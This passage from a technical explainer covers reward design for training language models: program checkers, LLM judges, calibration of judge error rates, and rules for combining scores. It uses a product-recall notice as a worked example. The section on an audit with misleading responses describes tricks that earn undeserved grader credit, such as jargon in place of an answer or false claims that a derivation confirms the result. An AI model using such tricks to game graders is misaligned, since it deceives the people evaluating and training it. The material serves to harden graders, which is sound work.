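3. A program converts each amount to a currency code and a whole number of cents, and removes duplicates.
4. The item passes if exactly one amount remains and it is 4,860 cents in euros.

| Wording in the notice | Totals extracted | After conversion | Score |
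|---|---|---|---|
| "a total refund of 48.60 euros" | 48.60 euros | EUR 4860 | 1 |
| "Total refund: 48,60 EUR" | 48,60 EUR | EUR 4860 | 1 |
| "45 euros plus 3.60 postage, 48.60 euros in all" | 48.60 euros | EUR 4860 | 1 |
| "We will refund 45 euros and 3.60 postage" | none | none | 0 |
| "a total refund of 48.60 dollars" | 48.60 dollars | USD 4860 | 0 |
| "a total refund of 48.60 euros", then "total refund: 45.00 euros" | both | EUR 4860, EUR 4500 | 0 |

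The decimal comma needs care in step 3. Some mathematics graders delete commas before they parse a number, because English uses commas to separate thousands. They would read 48,60 as 4860 and fail a correct notice. In prices, two digits after the comma mean cents and three mean thousands. A weight of "1,234 kg" is ambiguous unless the writer's convention is known.

The extractor collects every candidate total so that the program can detect contradictions like the one in the notice with two totals. If the extractor returned only 48.60 or only 45.00, the program could not detect the contradiction. The notice would pass or fail depending on which value was returned, and the result might change on a second scoring. With a list, the program can apply the rule that a customer should find only one total. The extractor still has to treat "not 45 euros, as we wrote last week, but 48.60" as containing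 only one current total.

The comparison method matters as much as the extraction. RLR3's text verifier, designed for transcribing text from images, gives partial credit based on how similar two strings are. If similarity is measured by the number of characters to change, "43.60" would score 0.8 against "48.60" because one character in five differs, although the refund is wrong by five euros. RLR3's expression verifier gives only 0 or 1. It keeps units in the item's wording and out of the target, so the extractor has to detect when an amount is in dollars. If the extractor also outputs the currency, the program can check it instead.

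Mathematics graders can often extract a response's answer without a model. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, reads it from between fixed tags. This takes little compute and gives the same result each time, but the model being trained must learn to write the tags, and a customer notice has no natural place for them.

### What the extractor and the judge may see

Yu and colleagues' main safeguard, which they call minimal exposure, is to show each grader only what it needs. The extractor gets the text of the question, the response, the item and the name of the verifier, but not the target. The judge does get a reference answer, because it has to compare meanings. Neither sees the image the question is about, because a model that can see the image may work out the answer itself and credit the response with it.

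If the response contains no answer, the extractor must return an empty value. It must also leave badly formatted coordinates unchanged so that the verifier handles the error.

The recall notice shows a limit of this arrangement. RLR3's extractor can safely read the question because the answer usually depends on the image. But the retailer's prompt contains the figure 48.60, so an extractor that reads the prompt can find the target even when it isn't supplied separately. For constraints that the user states outright, the extractor should receive the response and the rubric item but not the prompt.

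### An audit with misleading responses

Yu and colleagues tested these safeguards on 1,000 responses designed to get credit they didn't deserve, with 250 of each of four kinds. Some discussed the problem but gave no final answer, some were fluent but off topic, and some gave a plausible wrong answer. The rest were adversarial and used tricks that an earlier search had found to work, such as replacing the answer with impressive jargon, claiming that a series of formulas reduces to the right result, or reasoning well and then choosing the wrong option. Two language models checked each response and its labels beforehand.

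The table gives accuracy on ordinary responses and, for the other columns, the percentage of false positives.

| Setting | Ordinary responses (accuracy) | No final answer | Off topic | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 as designed | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| No restriction, target visible | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
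| Verifier removed | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

On ordinary responses the four settings perform almost the same, and removing the verifier looks slightly better, so a developer who tested only on these would have no reason to keep it. On misleading responses, removing the verifier raises false positives from 11.5% to 15.1% when there is no final answer and from 18.0% to 21.2% when the response is adversarial. The differences are consistent in direction, but the audit has no error bars and only 250 responses of each kind, so gaps of three or four points are only suggestive, and those in the off-topic column mean little.

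One adversarial response fooled the judge much as the unnamed boiler had. The question asked which of six books in a price list was the cheapest, and the correct answer was the book about Asia, at 10 dollars. The response copied several prices into an elaborate calculation with integrals and limits, then concluded that the derivation "confirms the identity of the least expensive book" without naming it. The judge gave full credit based on the price of 10 next to "Asia". The extractor again found no stated answer.

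The audit also reports separate false positive rates for the two paths in RLR3 as designed. The extraction path had a lower rate than the judged path on three of the four kinds of response, for example 3.2% against 8.7% on plausible wrong answers. On adversarial responses, the extraction path gave undeserved credit more often, in 21.4% of cases against 13.7% for the judged path.

So only the second half of the extraction path is deterministic. A language model supplies the value, and the program always gives the same verdict on the same value. If a misleading response leads the extractor to return the right answer, the program will mark it correct. Deciding which of several figures is a response's final answer takes interpretation, even when the instructions describe the job as copying. Even on ordinary responses, the trained extractor returned an acceptable value only 96.3% of the time.

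The program appears to help most on the items that are easiest to attack, so its higher false-positive rate is not a reason to give those items to the judge. The two paths score different items, and the ones with a verifier often ask for the final answer, which the attacks target. The published averages imply that extraction items made up about 56% of the adversarial cases. If the false-positive rate on the judged items stayed at 13.7% when Yu and colleagues removed the verifier, the rate on the former extraction items must have risen from 21.4% to about 27%.

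Another program could catch some of the remaining errors by checking whether the extracted value appears in the response. Chen and colleagues use a similar check in building StudyBench, where a model must support its claims with short quotations from textbooks and a program rejects any quotation that is not in the source. In RLR3, the check would reject "book about Asia" if an extractor supplied it for a response that never used the phrase. It would not help with a recall notice that mentions 48.60 euros as the purchase price, because the figure is in the text and only its role is wrong.

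## Calibrating the judge's scores against the program's

Most program checks return 0 or 1, but judges' scores come in several formats. VerIF's judge outputs yes or no. RLR3's judge gives each item 0, 0.5 or 1. Weng and colleagues have a model label each item yes, part or no, and they convert these labels to 1, 0.5 and 0. They also have it give a separate overall mark from 0 to 10. RLCF's judge gives each item a mark from 0 to 100, and the developers average 25 such marks.

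Dividing the judge's marks by 10 or 100 puts every score between 0 and 1, so a mark of 85 can't outweigh a program's 1, but equal scores still may not mean the same thing. The table shows plausible judge marks for the three recall notices in each format, after rescaling, and the resulting rewards. Only notice P has a mediocre tone and explanation.

| Judge's format | Mark for mediocre | Mark for good | P | Q | R |
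|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, lenient judge | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Yes or no, strict judge | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Three levels | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

The notices are the same in every row, yet P comes first, last, second or almost level with R.

Judges with a fine scale also tend to avoid the highest and lowest scores. In one example from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the prompt asks for a sentence with the word "dense". Two good sentences got 100 from the program but 97.3 and 96.6 from the judge. At the low end, an answer about dyspraxia that switched to Chinese halfway through still got 13.6.

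Two judges that use the same format can still differ in how high they score overall. In *Rubricon*, a Handshake AI paper on generating rubrics, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same saved responses against the same physician-written rubrics. The average score was 0.74 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.68 with GPT-5 mini and 0.57 with Claude Sonnet 5. A second trained model scored lower with all three judges, by 0.032, 0.027 and 0.035 respectively. The average therefore varied by 0.17 across judges, while the gap between the two models varied by only 0.008.

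### The effective weight of an item

The second kind of agreement matters more for training, because training uses only the score differences within a response group. The judge's influence depends on how much its score rises when a response satisfies the item.

Let t be the average score that a grader gives to responses that satisfy an item, and f the average score that it gives to responses that don't. For a yes-or-no grader, t is the share of satisfying responses that it credits, and f is its false positive rate. An item of weight w then adds wt to the weighted sum on average if the response satisfies it, and wf if it doesn't. Satisfying the item therefore raises the expected sum by

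wt − wf = w(t − f)

An item's effective weight is its rubric weight multiplied by t − f, where t is the share of responses meeting the criterion that the grader credits, and f is the share of the other responses that it credits. A perfect grader has t = 1 and f = 0, so the item keeps its full weight. If the judge credits 90% of the notices with a suitable tone and 20% of the others, t − f is 0.70, and the tone item's weight of 2 becomes an effective weight of 1.4. If the same rates apply to clarity, the two judged items have a combined effective weight of 2.8 instead of 4. With perfect programs on the other three items and the same rubric weights, the judge's share of the reward falls from 40% to about 32%.

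Programs lose weight in the same way when they reject correct answers. The next table applies the formula to an item of weight 3. The first two rows use the rates from HERO's stress test. The last two use results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reported in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders.

| Grader | t | f | t − f | Weight 3 acts as |
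|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based checker, hard-to-compare answers | 0.101 | 0.003 | 0.098 | 0.29 |
| Best rule-based checker, hard-to-compare answers | 0.684 | 0 | 0.684 | 2.05 |
| Judge in the tone example | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.10 |
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0.896 | 0 | 0.896 | 2.69 |
| Model judge, MATH-500 | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.502 | 1.51 |

On MATH-500, the program gives a much stronger signal than the judge. On awkward answers, even the best program gives a slightly weaker signal than the hypothetical tone judge, and the strictest program leaves the item with a tenth of its weight. A developer who gives an item a high weight because "a program checks it" may therefore get very little signal from it.

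Statisticians call t − f Youden's index, or J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a single faulty grader and finds that the model improves if J is above zero, stalls if J is zero, and gets worse if J is below zero, however much computing power the developer adds. The size of J mostly affects how fast the model changes.

Two graders with the same J can harm training by different amounts. Gupta and Joshi cite that work's results on code generation, where the trained model scored 20.8 with a clean reward. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. So a strict grader is somewhat safer than a lenient one with the same J.

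### What repeated sampling can fix

A judge can give the same response different scores because language models usually generate text partly at random. RLCF deliberately increases this randomness so that its 25 scores vary, then averages them. If single scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the mean of 25 scores has a standard deviation of only 3, and the mean of five has one of about 7.

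On one machine with eight H100 GPUs, grading the filtered training data took 32 hours with 3 samples per item, 40 with 5, 72 with 10 and 92 with 25. Models trained on scores from fewer samples did about as well on two instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval and InFoBench. On a third, FollowBench, using fewer than 25 samples gave less consistent gains, with clear losses on constraints about content and situation. Five samples keep most of the benefit of 25 in less than half the time, but the losses are on the items that most need a judge.

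Sampling the judge repeatedly helps only if its errors are random. Suppose that the tone judge, with t = 0.90 and f = 0.20, has a 90% chance of passing each suitable notice and a 20% chance of passing each unsuitable one each time it is sampled. A majority vote over five verdicts then passes 99% of the suitable notices and 6% of the unsuitable ones, which raises t − f from 0.70 to 0.93. If the judge instead always fails the same tenth of the suitable notices, perhaps because they apologize without the word "sorry", and always passes the same fifth of the unsuitable ones, t − f stays at 0.70 however many verdicts are sampled.

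Measurements suggest that many of a judge's errors persist when it is sampled repeatedly. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested voting on RuVerBench, a benchmark of rubric items with human labels. (The paper shares authors with VerIF, but the first author is a different Peng.) Most of the gain came within three to five votes, and further votes added little. In *Rubricon*, GPT-5 mini repeated its own verdict on 97.2% of items over eight runs but agreed with experts far less often, so more samples could hardly improve its accuracy.

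### Correcting the scores

If a developer knows t and f, a simple formula removes the bias from a score s:

corrected score = (s − f) / (t − f)

With t = 0.90 and f = 0.20, a yes becomes (1 − 0.20)/0.70, or about 1.14, and a no becomes about −0.29. Individual scores now fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but satisfying responses average 1 (0.90 × 1.14 − 0.10 × 0.29) and the others average 0, as they should.

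The correction also increases variance, because dividing by 0.70 scales up the judge's random errors along with the signal. Their standard deviation grows by a factor of 1.43 and their variance by about 2. If t − f were 0.10, the standard deviation would grow tenfold and the variance a hundredfold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when t − f is small.

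In a weighted sum, the correction has the same effect on training as a change of weight, because subtracting the group's mean cancels the subtracted f and leaves only the division. Correcting the tone score is therefore equivalent to raising the item's weight from 2 to 2.86. This restores the judge's intended influence but doesn't make its verdicts more accurate, so one wrong verdict on tone now moves the notice's reward by 0.29 instead of 0.20.

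El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, tested a correction of this kind on rewards with a single yes-or-no verdict. With such rewards, the division alone would have no effect under standard GRPO, because it stretches the group's standard deviation as much as the rewards, so the method also adjusts for the noise in the standard deviation. To check the theory, they first flipped correct verdicts at known rates. They then estimated the error rates of an existing reward model, and the correction based on these estimates raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. The gains may be smaller elsewhere because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, these experiments omitted a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change the model. Restoring it lifted the uncorrected baseline by about 6 points in a short test.

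A bigger problem is that the formula uses one pair of rates for all prompts, while real judges are better on some prompts than on others. If half the prompts are easy to judge, with t = 0.98 and f = 0.05, and half are hard, with t = 0.82 and f = 0.35, the averages are again 0.90 and 0.20. After the correction, an item of weight 2 acts as 2.66 on the easy prompts and 1.34 on the hard ones, so its effective weight averages 2 but is wrong on every prompt.

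Real differences can be much larger. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without reference answers rejected 0.6% of the correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that errors were similarly concentrated when unit tests were too easy to pass. Training with these tests did no measurable harm on average, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs, mostly on tasks that a developer could have identified in advance.

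The rates also drift as the model trains. The judge in the study of easy and hard problems caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers (f = 0.32) but only 17% of a strong model's (f = 0.83), presumably because the strong model's mistakes were more convincing. If t had stayed at 0.90, t − f would have dropped from 0.58 to 0.07, and a correction computed for the weak model would have left the item with about an eighth of its intended weight. The study compared different models, not stages of one training run, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured the drift directly during reinforcement learning. Still, a developer who uses the correction should periodically re-estimate the rates with fresh responses.

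### Estimating the two rates

Finding t and f requires a sample of responses labelled by people. For the tone item, the retailer's staff could read 200 notices and mark which are calm and apologetic. Then t is the share of notices accepted by staff that the judge also accepts, and f is the share of notices rejected by staff that the judge accepts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same estimates in terms of sensitivity (t) and specificity (1 − f).

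Suppose that the staff accept 100 notices and reject 100, and that the judge accepts 90 of the first hundred and 20 of the second. The estimate of t − f is 0.70. With n₁ satisfying and n₀ unsatisfying responses, its standard error is

√( t(1 − t)/n₁ + f(1 − f)/n₀ ) = √( 0.09/100 + 0.16/100 ) = 0.05

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.60 to 0.80. So after 200 labels, the retailer knows only that the tone item's weight of 2 acts as a weight between about 1.2 and 1.6. Halving the interval's width would take about 800 labels.

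The balance of the sample also matters. If 180 of the 200 notices had a suitable tone, the estimate of f would use only the other 20, and the interval would run from about 0.52 to 0.88. It helps to find or write more bad examples. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes an adaptive way to divide the labelling between the two groups to shorten the interval.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a sample of this size to test how well GPT-5.4 could judge whether two points from different reviews of the same paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. That gives t = 0.871 and f = 0.032, and the formula above gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.93 for t − f. The study then applies the two rates to 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates hold for all of them.

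The aim there was to estimate how many pairs were similar overall, and the correction works best for aggregate estimates like this. If a judge credits 69% of a large set of responses, the corrected estimate is (0.69 − 0.20)/0.70, or 70%, and the random errors mostly cancel. In training, each response gets its own corrected score, and errors cancel much less in a group of eight or sixteen.

Labelling responses for each item separately isn't feasible for a training set with tens of thousands of items. Developers could pool similar items, such as all those about tone, and estimate one pair of rates for each type, but this again assumes that the judge is equally good on all items within a type. Human labellers also make mistakes. In RuVerBench, two independent sets of labels agreed on 90.4% of the items before the researchers settled the disagreements. Labelling the 2,458 items took about 500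 hours, or 12 minutes each, though the texts were far longer than a recall notice.

### Fitted calibration curves

Two rates completely describe a yes-or-no judge, but for a judge that scores from 0 to 100, they ignore the difference between a 70 and a 90. A calibration curve, also estimated from labelled responses, converts each score into the probability that a person would consider the item satisfied.

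A logistic curve has a fixed S shape and two adjustable numbers, a and b:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

With a = −6 and b = 8, a rescaled mark of 0.75 becomes a probability of 0.50, a mark of 0.90 becomes 0.77, and full marks become only 0.88. A modest sample is enough to fit the two numbers, but the curve fits badly if the judge's errors don't follow an S shape.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher mark never means a lower probability. Suppose that people accept 10% of the notices marked 60, 40% of those marked 70, 30% of those marked 80 and 85% of those marked 90, with equally many notices at each mark. The values for 70 and 80 are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns 35% to both. The item then no longer helps to rank a notice marked 70 against one marked 80. Isotonic regression also needs more labels than a logistic curve, which, with a positive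 b, preserves the order of the marks and changes only the gaps between them.

Program scores need to be calibrated too. If half of the responses are correct, and a checker accepts 68.4% of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones, a rejected response has a 24% chance of being correct, so its calibrated score should be 0.24 instead of 0.

A calibrated probability of 0.8 means the same thing whichever grader gave it, but calibration doesn't restore an item's weight. If half of the notices have a suitable tone, the judge with t = 0.90 and f = 0.20 is right about 82% of the notices it passes, and 11% of those it fails are in fact suitable. Replacing its verdicts with 0.82 and 0.11 lowers the effective weight from 1.4 to about 1.0, while the correction formula would raise it to 2. Calibration thus reduces an unreliable grader's influence, which seems safer for training because a wrong verdict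 then does less damage. If an item is too important for its weight to be reduced, the developer needs a better grader.

The curve also depends on what share of responses satisfy the item, so it becomes outdated when that share changes, even if t and f stay the same. If training raises the share of notices with a suitable tone from 50% to 90%, a "no" from the same judge will be wrong 53% of the time instead of 11%.

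None of the five pipelines fits such a curve to human labels. Several were designed to avoid human labelling, and they rely on rescaling and better verdicts instead.

### Rewording items until judge and author agree

Some errors come from the rubric item rather than the judge. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) describes how experts at the data company Surge AI test every item before using it. The expert writes the item, grades a reference response by hand and checks whether the judge gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, the expert looks for an ambiguity and rewrites the item. The expert then edits the response so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too.

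One item required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart". The item's author then specified that it meant poetic alliteration, the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds, and the judge gave the right verdict both for poems with alliteration and for poems without it. The experts also learned to include the answer in the wording of a factual item, so that the judge can compare the response with it instead of recalling the answer.

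The flip is useful because a judge that answers yes to everything passes the first check but fails the second. Two verdicts are still weak evidence, however. A judge with t = 0.90 and f = 0.20 would pass both checks 72% of the time, so the procedure finds badly worded items but doesn't establish that the judge is accurate on the rest.

For the recall notice, "calm, apologetic tone" could become "apologizes for the inconvenience and neither blames the customer nor exaggerates the danger". A judge would probably apply this more consistently, but it would also pass a notice that meets all three conditions and still sounds cold. Better agreement may therefore mean losing some of what the retailer wanted. Rewriting items this way is also slow. A team of experts could do it for Mehta and colleagues' training set, which has 1,000 prompts with 10 to 40 items each, but RLCF has 130,000 prompts with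 checklists that a model wrote.

Changing the judge's general instructions takes less work, but the effect is hard to predict. Peng and colleagues used a fifth of RuVerBench to test instructions that required every item to be satisfied explicitly and completely. On tasks in which an AI agent writes code, these instructions raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Strict instructions should reduce both t and f, so they help a judge that is too lenient and harm one that is already strict enough.

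### Training the judge

RLR3 improves the judge itself. Yu and colleagues had several frontier models grade sample responses and kept the median score for each item. They then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, which serves as RLR3's combined extractor and judge. It received one reward for correctly formatted output and another for the share of items it graded correctly. The table shows its accuracy on 1,000 held-out responses.

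| Version | Judged items | All items | Responses with every item correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.0% | 71.7% | 51.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 91.4% | 94.3% | 85.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93.1% | 95.0% | 87.3% |

The figure for all items starts below the one for judged items because the untrained model makes routing errors. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model the task by training it to imitate example gradings, accounts for 22.6 of the 23.3 points gained. Reinforcement learning adds less than one point.

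The last column is lower because errors compound across the items in a response. The test responses have 3.15 items on average. If errors were independent, a grader with 95.0% accuracy per item would get a whole response right in 0.95^3.15 of cases, or about 85%, close to the 87.3% observed. For the untrained model, the same calculation gives 35%, well below the observed 51.9%, so its errors must have clustered in certain responses. On a rubric of 19 items, the median in ComplexConstraints, a grader with 95% accuracy and independent errors would make at least one mistake in 62% of responses. One mistake shifts a weighted average by that item's share of the weight, and under a gate it can cancel the reward.

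The labels are a weak point because Yu and colleagues take them from the median of several frontier models, not from people. The 95.0% agreement therefore measures how well the small model reproduces its teachers. If all the teachers label sarcasm as calm, the trained judge will too, and the test will count that as correct.

### Tests against human labels

Two studies from 2026 compare judges with people, item by item. RuVerBench covers 1,615 items about research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens, and 843 about the work of coding agents, whose records average about 49,400 tokens. The benchmark measures balanced accuracy, the average of t and 1 − f, so t − f equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1.

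| Judge | Research reports, balanced accuracy | t − f | Coding agents, balanced accuracy | t − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 0.89 | 86.5 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 0.83 | 89.4 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.3 | 0.79 | 70.8 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 0.71 | 72.3 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 0.03 | 61.7 | 0.23 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 0.89 | 90.5 | 0.81 |

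The best judges match human annotators on reports and come close on coding, and models released since the test probably do better. Cheaper models matter more for training, because the judge has to score every response at every step. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the judge that Weng and colleagues use, an item of weight 2 would act as if it had a weight of nearly 1.6 on reports, 0.8 on coding work, and less than 0.5 on items about tool use. Their prompts ask for much shorter texts, so the figure for reports is probably the best guide.

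Peng and colleagues read the errors and found two main patterns. Sometimes a judge counted an item as satisfied on partial evidence, which raises f. Sometimes it added requirements that the item didn't contain, which lowers t. Which error was more common depended on the task. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding agents and lenient with reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the opposite. Rates measured on one kind of task are therefore a poor guide to the same judge's rates on another.

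Agreement was much lower on rubrics that demand professional knowledge. Tkachenko and colleagues compared four judges with expert labels on more than 3,400 response-item pairs from a benchmark covering finance, consulting and physics. They report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5 mini had the highest kappa, 0.581, although the judges included larger models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. When about half of the items are satisfied, kappa is close to t − f, so with GPT-5 mini as the judge, an item of weight 2 would have an effective weight of roughly 1.2.

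People without the relevant expertise did even worse. On 367 of the items, their kappa with the experts was 0.281, compared with 0.455 for GPT-5 mini. A developer who uses non-expert annotators to calibrate a judge on professional rubrics may be correcting it with labels that agree less with experts than the judge's own scores do.

Differences in design partly explain the gap between the two studies. RuVerBench removed ambiguous items, about 6% of the source material, and rechecked every disputed label. In *Rubricon*, the judge saw the response and the item but not the original prompt. Model-written training rubrics don't get this kind of cleaning, so the lower figures may be more realistic for specialist topics.

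### The time cost of judging

A program checks a word count in a fraction of a second, while a judge has to process the response for every rubric item. Weng and colleagues measured how much this slows training on average over the first 100 steps.

| Reward | Seconds per step | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 313 | |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B judges after all responses are finished | 563 | 79.9% |
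| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B judges while others are being written | 449 | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B judges while others are being written | 337 | 7.7% |

Overlapping the two jobs saves nearly two minutes per step without reducing accuracy. The drop to 7.7% comes from switching to a faster but worse judge. On RewardBench v2, which tests whether a scorer prefers the better response, the full hybrid reward scored 85.1 with the slower judge and 78.1 with the faster one. The percentages also don't account for the judge's own GPUs. In the main experiments it used 16, as many as the model being trained.

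Weng and colleagues save more time by having the judge skip written reasoning on items of weight 1 or 2, after early trials showed no noticeable loss. If the judge is less accurate without reasoning, these items lose some of their effective weight, which was already small.

Asking about several items in one call, as RLR3 does, also saves time. On research reports in RuVerBench, this had small, mixed effects. On coding work, every judge tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items, often by more than ten points. RLR3 probably loses little accuracy, because its rubrics have about three items and its responses are far shorter than a coding record. A rubric of 19 items would be safer to judge in small batches.

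## Combining the scores into one reward

Each recall notice gets five scores, but training requires a single number. The rule for combining them determines how much a good score on one item can make up for a bad score on another. The table shows the results of nine rules on the same three notices. P passes every item checked by a program but gets half marks for tone and clarity, Q states the wrong refund, and R is eleven words too long.

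| Rule | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average over items | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Average of a program block and a judge block, items unweighted | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Average of two all-or-nothing verdicts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product of two all-or-nothing verdicts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted geometric mean of the two blocks | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Gate on the refund total | 0.80 | 0 | 0.90 |
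| Gate on every program item | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap of 0.50 for a wrong refund total | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Bands, divided by the refund total | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1.05 |

Every notice comes first, alone or in a tie, under at least one of these rules.

### Weighted averages

A weighted average fixes how much a gain on one item offsets a loss on another. Out of 10 points, P loses 2 for tone and clarity, Q loses 3 for the refund, and R loses 1 for the word limit, so R ranks first, P second and Q third. Q would overtake P if the refund's weight fell below 2, and P would overtake R if the word limit's weight rose above 2.

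An item is decisive if it outweighs all the others together, because passing all the others can't then make up for failing it. The refund item would need a weight above 7 to be decisive. At 8, the rewards become 0.87 for P, 0.47 for Q and 0.93 for R. But tone and clarity then share only 27% of the reward instead of 40%, so they have less influence on training.

When code can test an item, RLCF averages the program's verdict with the judge's mark for that item. It then takes a weighted average over all the items. If the judge miscounted R's words and gave full marks for length, the item would score 0.5, and R's reward would be 0.95 instead of 0.90. Averaging the two grades is reasonable when the program and the judge make different kinds of mistakes, but for a word count it mixes an estimate into an exact result.

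### Averages over graders

VerIF and the prompt-level specification framework average over graders instead of items. In the simplest version, the programs' results form one block, the judge's scores form another, and each block counts for half:

reward = (share of program items passed + mean judge score) / 2

P gets (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. Q and R each pass two of the three program items and get full marks from the judge, which gives them (0.67 + 1)/2, or 0.83.

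P drops from second place to last for two reasons. This version ignores the item weights, so a wrong refund lowers the reward by about 0.17, the same as eleven extra words. The judged items also make up half of the reward instead of 40%, so P's half marks on them lower its reward by 0.25 instead of 0.20. Keeping the item weights inside each block puts R ahead again with 0.92, but P and Q then tie at 0.75.

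Under a block average, an item has less influence when more items share its block, so adding easy checks dilutes the important ones. Suppose the retailer adds a fourth program check that all three notices pass, such as a greeting in the first line. Q and R both rise to 0.88, because each failure now removes a quarter of the block's score instead of a third.

In VerIF, Peng and colleagues score each block 1 or 0. The code score is 1 only if the response meets every hard constraint, and the judge's score is 1 only if it meets every soft one. They define the reward as either the average or the product of the two scores, and use the average in their experiments. Q and R get 0 from the code and 1 from the judge. P gets 1 from the code but 0 from the judge, because it earned only half marks on the soft constraints. All three average 0.5, so the model learns nothing from the group. The product would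 give all three 0, with the same effect.

Asking the judge for one verdict on all the soft constraints saves judge calls, but a response that breaks one constraint gets the same verdict as a response that breaks them all. Prompts in VerIF's training set have nearly five soft constraints on average. If a model meets each of five constraints 80% of the time, independently, it meets all five only 33% of the time.

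### A holistic mark with a fading weight

Weng and colleagues average up to three scores, each between 0 and 1. These are the weighted rubric score, the share of checkers that the response passes (code) and the judge's rescaled overall mark (holistic). If h is the weight of the holistic score, then

with checkers: reward = (rubric + code + h × holistic) / (2 + h)

without checkers: reward = (rubric + h × holistic) / (1 + h)

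Weng and colleagues set h to 1 when they use the reward only to rank existing responses. During training, they lower it linearly from 1 to 0 over 800 steps, roughly the length of a run. They reason that early responses to a prompt differ a lot in overall quality, which a holistic mark captures, while later responses differ mostly in details, which the rubric and the checkers capture better. They did not systematically compare this schedule with others, such as a constant weight.

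The schedule can change how the same texts rank. Suppose the recall notice's only checker tests the word limit, and the rubric covers the other four items with their usual weights. The judge gives P an overall mark of 6 out of 10 and gives Q and R 9 each, overlooking Q's wrong total.

| Training step | h | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
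| 800 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Q scores highest at first, and P overtakes it at about step 500. R scores lowest throughout, although it scored highest under the weighted average over items. The word limit is the only checker, so it makes up a third of the reward at the start and half at the end. By the end, R loses 0.50 for being eleven words over the limit.

Ten checkers would have the same combined weight as this one. If the framework also extracted the date and the refund as required strings, R would pass two of the three checkers and finish with a reward of 0.83. With ten checkers, a single failure would lower the reward by 0.05 at the end of training. The word limit's weight depends on how many other constraints the user happened to state, so nobody has to set it for each prompt. Most prompts in this training set have few checkable constraints, so each one tends to count heavily.

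Prompts without checkers also use a different scale. At the end of training, a response with a rubric score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6 if its prompt has no checkers, but 0.8 if the prompt has some and the response passes them all. This difference in level doesn't matter when the algorithm compares responses to the same prompt, but the size of the gaps between rewards does. Two responses whose rubric scores differ by 0.2 get rewards that differ by 0.2 without checkers and by 0.1 with them. Since Weng and colleagues don't divide by the group's standard deviation, the same difference in rubric scores has half as much effect on training when the prompt has a checker.

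### Multiplying instead of adding

Under a product, a high score from one grader cannot make up for a zero from the other. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cowork-Gym*, use a softened product to train Alibaba's office agents, which work on files alongside a simulated user. Code checks the files and other exact requirements, and a judge scores the content against a rubric. If C is the code score, M is the judge's score and w is the code's share of the weight, then

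reward = C^w × M^(1 − w)

This is a weighted geometric mean, and the reward is 0 if either score is 0.

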